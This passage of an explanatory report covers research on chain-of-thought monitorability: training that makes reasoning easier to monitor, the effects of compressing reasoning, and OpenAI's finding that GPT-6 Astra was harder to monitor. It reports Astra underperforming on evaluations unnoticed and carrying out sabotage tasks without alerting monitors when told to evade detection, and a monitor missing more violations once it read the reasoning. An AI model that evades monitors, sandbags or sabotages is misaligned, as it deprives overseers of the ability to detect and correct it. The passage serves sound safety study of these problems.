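The reward is high when reading the reasoning makes the answer much easier to predict. It uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. The researchers tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable: one had its chain of thought compressed, one was trained against a monitor, and one was fine-tuned on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, monitors also became better at predicting unsafe responses.

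The method puts pressure directly on the chain of thought, which OpenAI tries to avoid. It pushes the model to say more about its answer, but reasoning can predict an answer well and still leave out the motive for it. A provider would need to test for motives separately before relying on the method.

Compression is the case closest to everyday tuning, since companies want shorter reasoning to save time and money. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that training a model to reason more briefly does not always make its reasoning less faithful or harder to monitor. Together with Bakker and Anwar's compressed model, this suggests that the effect depends on how a developer shortens the reasoning, so each method needs its own test.

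### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026 as its most capable widely deployed model at the time, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it could underperform on evaluations unnoticed and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks without alerting the company's monitors. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. It also considered Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

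The overview says the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. But the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports a decrease in monitorability on the standard evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's phrase "substantial decrease".

OpenAI had also found that Astra could control its own chain of thought better than Sol could. Six months earlier, models had seemed to have reassuringly little of this control. Researchers told them, for example, to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in their reasoning. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

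In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined possible causes of declining monitorability. It studied controllability and how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning. If a model can do dangerous work without writing its reasoning, a monitor has nothing to read. Schulz's *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) had proposed a safety argument with two parts, that models cannot do such work without written reasoning and that monitors can detect any dangerous abilities the reasoning adds.

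OpenAI found that models reason better without a chain of thought when pre-training has made them better at predicting text, and after some architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. However, the March study had found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced controllability in open-weight models more than tenfold. Differences in the models or the training tasks may explain the conflicting results. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

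None of these explanations includes tuning for length, format or tone as a cause. The explanation most closely related to such tuning is model-generated data, because companies also reuse outputs when they train a style, as OpenAI did before goblins spread to GPT-5.5. Architecture has drawn more attention. Fortune (2026) reported that safety researchers objected to Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation before writing a token. Several worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further.

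OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). But seeing a model's reasoning does not always help the monitor. In a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, described by Exame, the later GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card does not explain the decline or give the number of records compared. The reasoning may have contained a plausible excuse for what the model had done. The institute also warned that models from the same family may share blind spots, but OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's own models to process the full reasoning.
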